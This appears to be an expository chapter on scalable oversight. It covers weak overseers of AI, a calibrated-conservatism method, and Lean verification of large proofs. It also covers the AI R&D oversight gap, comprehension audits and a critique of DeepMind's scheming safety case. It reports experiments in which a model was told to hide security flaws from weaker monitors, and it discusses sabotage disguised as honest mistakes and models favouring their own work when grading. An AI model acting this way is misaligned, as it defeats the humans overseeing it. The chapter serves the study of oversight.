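The suggested questions did not help, perhaps because only about 40% of them were, in experts' judgment, likely to lead anywhere useful. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among later participants, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks.

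The results of the ten people who worked without any help complicate that interpretation. If seeing GPT-4's answer first had badly distorted people's research, those who never saw it should have done better, but on average they did not. GPT-4 may have been wrong on the same questions where a non-expert's online research tends to mislead. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others. Good researchers could evidently find many of GPT-4's mistakes, but ten people are too few to show whether seeing its answers would have held them back.

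These results agree with a review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, in which people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to lose accuracy when the AI was the stronger partner and gain accuracy when the person was. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a more elaborate method helped human judges more than hearing a current frontier model argue for its own answer.

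### Calibrated conservatism

If a weak overseer cannot reliably tell good actions from bad ones, it can still become more cautious whenever something goes wrong. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, turned this idea into a method with a guarantee. The strong agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe default, and gives each a value. Several weak overseers score every action. The method then selects the action with the highest

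> value − λ × penalty

The penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between the action's score and the default's. It is multiplied by λ, which sets the level of caution. Suppose the agent values an ambitious action at 1 and the default at 0.25, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 1.5 in total. If λ is 0.4, the ambitious action is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the method selects it. If λ is 0.6, the action is worth only 0.1, and the method selects the default. Because the penalty counts differences in either direction, the method also penalizes actions that the overseers consider safer than the default.

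After each choice, the system learns whether the action was harmful and adjusts λ. With a target of 5% harmful actions and a step size of 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one, so one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. If more than one action in 20 were harmful, λ would keep rising until the method always chose the default, which is assumed to be harmless. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm therefore cannot exceed the target, whatever situations the agent meets.

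The researchers tested the method on 300 real programming problems. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort, and the quickest served as the default. About half the time, they secretly told Sonnet to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution, so in this experiment the strong model was trying to mislead its overseers. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the proposed solution and four random files from the project, and rated how suspicious the solution looked.

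The last column below is not part of the study. For comparison, it shows how many problems would be solved on average, at the same rate of sabotage, by choosing randomly between the quickest and the most thorough solution, without overseers.

| Rule | Sabotaged solutions accepted | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest solution | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
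| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept sabotage close to or below each target, as the theorem predicts. But it solved only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points more problems than random choice would have, or one to four problems out of 300. Most of the safety came from the feedback after each choice, and little from the overseers' ability to recognise sabotage. The feedback's clear advantage over a fixed random rule is that it adapts. When the share of sabotaged solutions jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the method stayed within about two points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well above that target.

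In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure with five Haiku 4.5 overseers, each watching for a different kind of unethical behaviour. Without oversight, 21.5% of its moves were violations. With oversight and a target rate of 10%, 10.9% were violations, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. Other copies of Sonnet 4.5 detected the violations, so the weaker overseers had help from a model as strong as the agent.

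In both tests, the system received feedback after every action on whether that action had been harmful. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds, with somewhat looser bounds, when this feedback is moderately delayed or contains random errors. The guarantee doesn't protect against harm that is never discovered. They also consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because λ rises only after harm has occurred.

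## Observations from places where weaker checkers review AI work

The researchers who ran those experiments could score the overseers because they already knew the right answers, but people who review AI systems' work in practice usually don't know them. Reviewers have succeeded most clearly in mathematics, where a simple program can verify a proof that hardly anyone could read.

### How a small program checks an enormous proof

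Formalising a proof means writing it in a language that a computer can check. Many mathematicians use the proof assistant Lean for this, as Duclaux and colleagues did for their theorems about program games. Lean has many tools for building proofs, and AI systems can write Lean too. Nobody has to trust the tools or the AI, because every finished proof goes to the kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. If a proof applies a theorem about primes to some number, for example, it must also contain a proof that the number is prime.

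The kernel doesn't search for proofs, so it is far weaker than the system that found this one. But it uses the same axioms as the prover, so a proof that passes establishes the theorem itself. Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, the kernel doesn't need to query the prover or use randomness.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a typo restricted a theorem to exponents both above 2 and below 2. No such exponents exist, so the statement would be vacuously true, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

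### Two formalisations from 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days. They generated about six billion tokens (short pieces of text), according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

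The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. A finite group is a finite collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another and each can be undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all. About a hundred mathematicians published the original proof in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a formal version in October.

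| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proof | 129 pages | About 15,000 pages |
| Time taken by AI agents | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 43.1 million |
| What people contributed | The one-line statement and occasional priorities | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |
| What the final statement depends on | Basic arithmetic | Definitions of 18 infinite families and 26 other groups |

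The Claude agents usually reviewed one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and these reviews sometimes failed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one agent approved on the last morning. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Such a mistake could waste a good deal of work, but it could not make the finished proof wrong, because Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof of the false lemma.

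The platform the agents used had checked each theorem separately, taking for granted the statements of the theorems it relied on. So when it marked the last theorem proved, an agent told the team that the result was still pending an independent check. The team then

1. recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform,
2. built them as a single project, in a way that fails if the proof leaves a step out or uses any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones,
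3. ran a tool that compared the final statement with a separate reference version and replayed the whole proof through the kernel, and
4. ran a second kernel, which other programmers had written independently, and which accepted everything.

Step 2 matters because a proof can appear to pass when it should not. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that allowed a bogus proof. The bug was outside the kernel, and the proof's list of axioms contained an extra axiom.

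The project also derives the version of Fermat's Last Theorem stated in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, so nobody has to trust the thousands of definitions the agents wrote. A badly chosen definition might have made the proof harder to finish, but it could not change the meaning of the final theorem. The theorem is also a Π1 claim, so even someone who doubts that Lean's axioms are true can accept it if they grant that the axioms are consistent.

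Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself and looked for cheating. He had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He read the roughly 100 flagged lines and found only a harmless convenience, and he considers a hack extremely unlikely.

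For the classification, people have more to check. If one of the definitions on the list accidentally covered too many groups, the theorem would be weaker than it looks, and the kernel could not detect this. Someone who knows group theory has to read those definitions, which are a tiny part of the 43 million lines.

The work on the classification uncovered mistakes that expert readers had missed for decades. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for the theorem, which they avoided by taking another route. A program with no mathematical insight therefore did better than the specialists at checking individual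 steps.

### The queue for human readers

A machine check settles whether a proof is correct, but mathematicians also want to understand it and build on it. When the Anthropic team asked Claude to assess its own proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude answered that it was "not readable as mathematics". The proof files contain no comments, and about two in five of their theorem statements also appear word for word in another file.

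The proof cannot go into Mathlib in this form. Mathlib's maintainers do not currently accept reviews by AI, and human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written submissions because most are poor. The Next Web reports around 3,000 open proposals, with more than 600 active in the review queue. Even skilled reviewers are short of time, and a kernel cannot do this work for them because they are judging whether code is clear, general and worth maintaining.

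Formal checking has changed when mathematicians announce results. A September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity describes researchers using Lean to verify a theorem before they write it up for readers. One of them, Buckmaster, held a result back because Lean had not yet verified it.

### Work that people have to grade by hand

Most work has no formal statement to check it against. The research group Epoch AI tested how well AI models could do its own staff's jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. In the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% when held to the standard Epoch expects of people, and that this sort of evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

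A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Someone relying on the index would have missed this 17-point gap, which people could see by reading the work.

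The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to save time by letting them grade.

In this trial, Epoch's staff could do the tasks better than the models could, but judging the models' work still took them considerable effort. The trial didn't measure how well they would grade work better than their own.

### The oversight gap

The work that AI companies need to check increasingly includes AI development itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight this work needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors.

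The oversight gap is different from the capability gap. Suppose a team can carefully review 1,000 changes a week. If its AI agents produce 5,000, four out of five go unreviewed, even if every one is easy to understand. The gap can also widen when a company has enough capable reviewers but skips reviews to save money or time.

Chan and colleagues list influences in both directions:

| Automation could widen the gap because | Automation could narrow the gap because |
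|---|---|
| Agents produce more code and experiments than people can read | People who no longer write routine code have more time to review |
| Researchers lose their detailed knowledge of the code | AI agents leave extensive logs, and companies can monitor them continuously |
| Companies may employ fewer researchers | AI tools may do some of the reviewing better or more cheaply |
| Faster progress raises the stakes of each decision | More capable systems may make fewer errors |

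Nobody has measured whether human reviewers are keeping up with the AI work they check. Chan and colleagues propose ways to track this, such as recording how researchers spend their time and which high-stakes decisions involve AI. They note that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

### What the companies have disclosed

Some indirect evidence has appeared since. Early in 2026, Google reported that AI generated 50% of its new code. By October, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, had cited reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that all put the figure at 75% or more. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

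In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while the number of human review comments per line fell. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, but it doesn't show that they are missing more errors, since some of the code may have needed less comment.

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. This means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the results. A person can approve a result without understanding it. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

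According to Bodkin and colleagues, there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production. Companies don't publish all their procedures, so some may use such protocols without saying so.

They mostly describe automated review. Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code, has outlined the steps by which organisations adopt AI, and places Anthropic at the third. At that step, the main safeguards are automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive as input, and people intervene only for exceptions. These arrangements may catch many errors, but organisations must then decide whether to trust the automatic reviewer.

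### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking human overseers with a "comprehension audit", in which independent auditors pick a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. As a group, these people must thoroughly understand its design, what the code does and how they produced it. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can pass. If failures recur, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything.

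As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no published assurance scheme for frontier AI yet makes such a test a condition for continuing development. Related experiments give the idea some support. In one, programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well afterwards. In another, people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision.

Sampling would reveal a widespread problem quickly. If nobody understands 10% of a company's projects, 20 randomly chosen audits have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If the problem affects one project in a thousand, the chance is only 2%. Someone who can explain a program well may still have overlooked a flaw that an AI system placed there deliberately, so the audits are better suited to preventing gradual neglect than to catching sabotage.

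### Google DeepMind's safety case

Companies also rely on human oversight when they argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model is unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the company, a model would need both some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this, and tests indicate that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

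The requirement for such great stealth rests on the premise that employees under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that a team of six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies behind this premise, which they call an intuitive analogy.

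They also offer two counterexamples in which ordinary controls let a single bad change through. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a mistake in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

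The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, whereas the safety case concerns deliberate deception. But the CrowdStrike case still weakens the premise, because a system trying to do harm might need only to make a change that looked like an honest mistake, which takes much less stealth than a long secret campaign.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. They could not establish whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release the model, or exactly which oversight applied to the teams using it. Their criticism shows a gap in the published argument, but the company's actual oversight may be better or worse than the argument implies.

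### Failures that nobody noticed

These records omit every failure that nobody noticed. The classification of finite simple groups gives an idea of how long such failures can last, because a stricter checker eventually reviewed the same material as the human readers. Most code and research never gets a second check that strict, so a low number of reported flaws may reflect either good work or poor reviewing.

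A company can estimate how many flaws its reviewers miss by planting some itself. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to misbehave, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and checks whether its normal oversight catches the attempt. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted flaws and find 30 real ones over the same period. If real flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 50 real flaws and reviewers missed about 20. If a capable system hid its flaws more carefully than the testers hid theirs, reviewers missed more.
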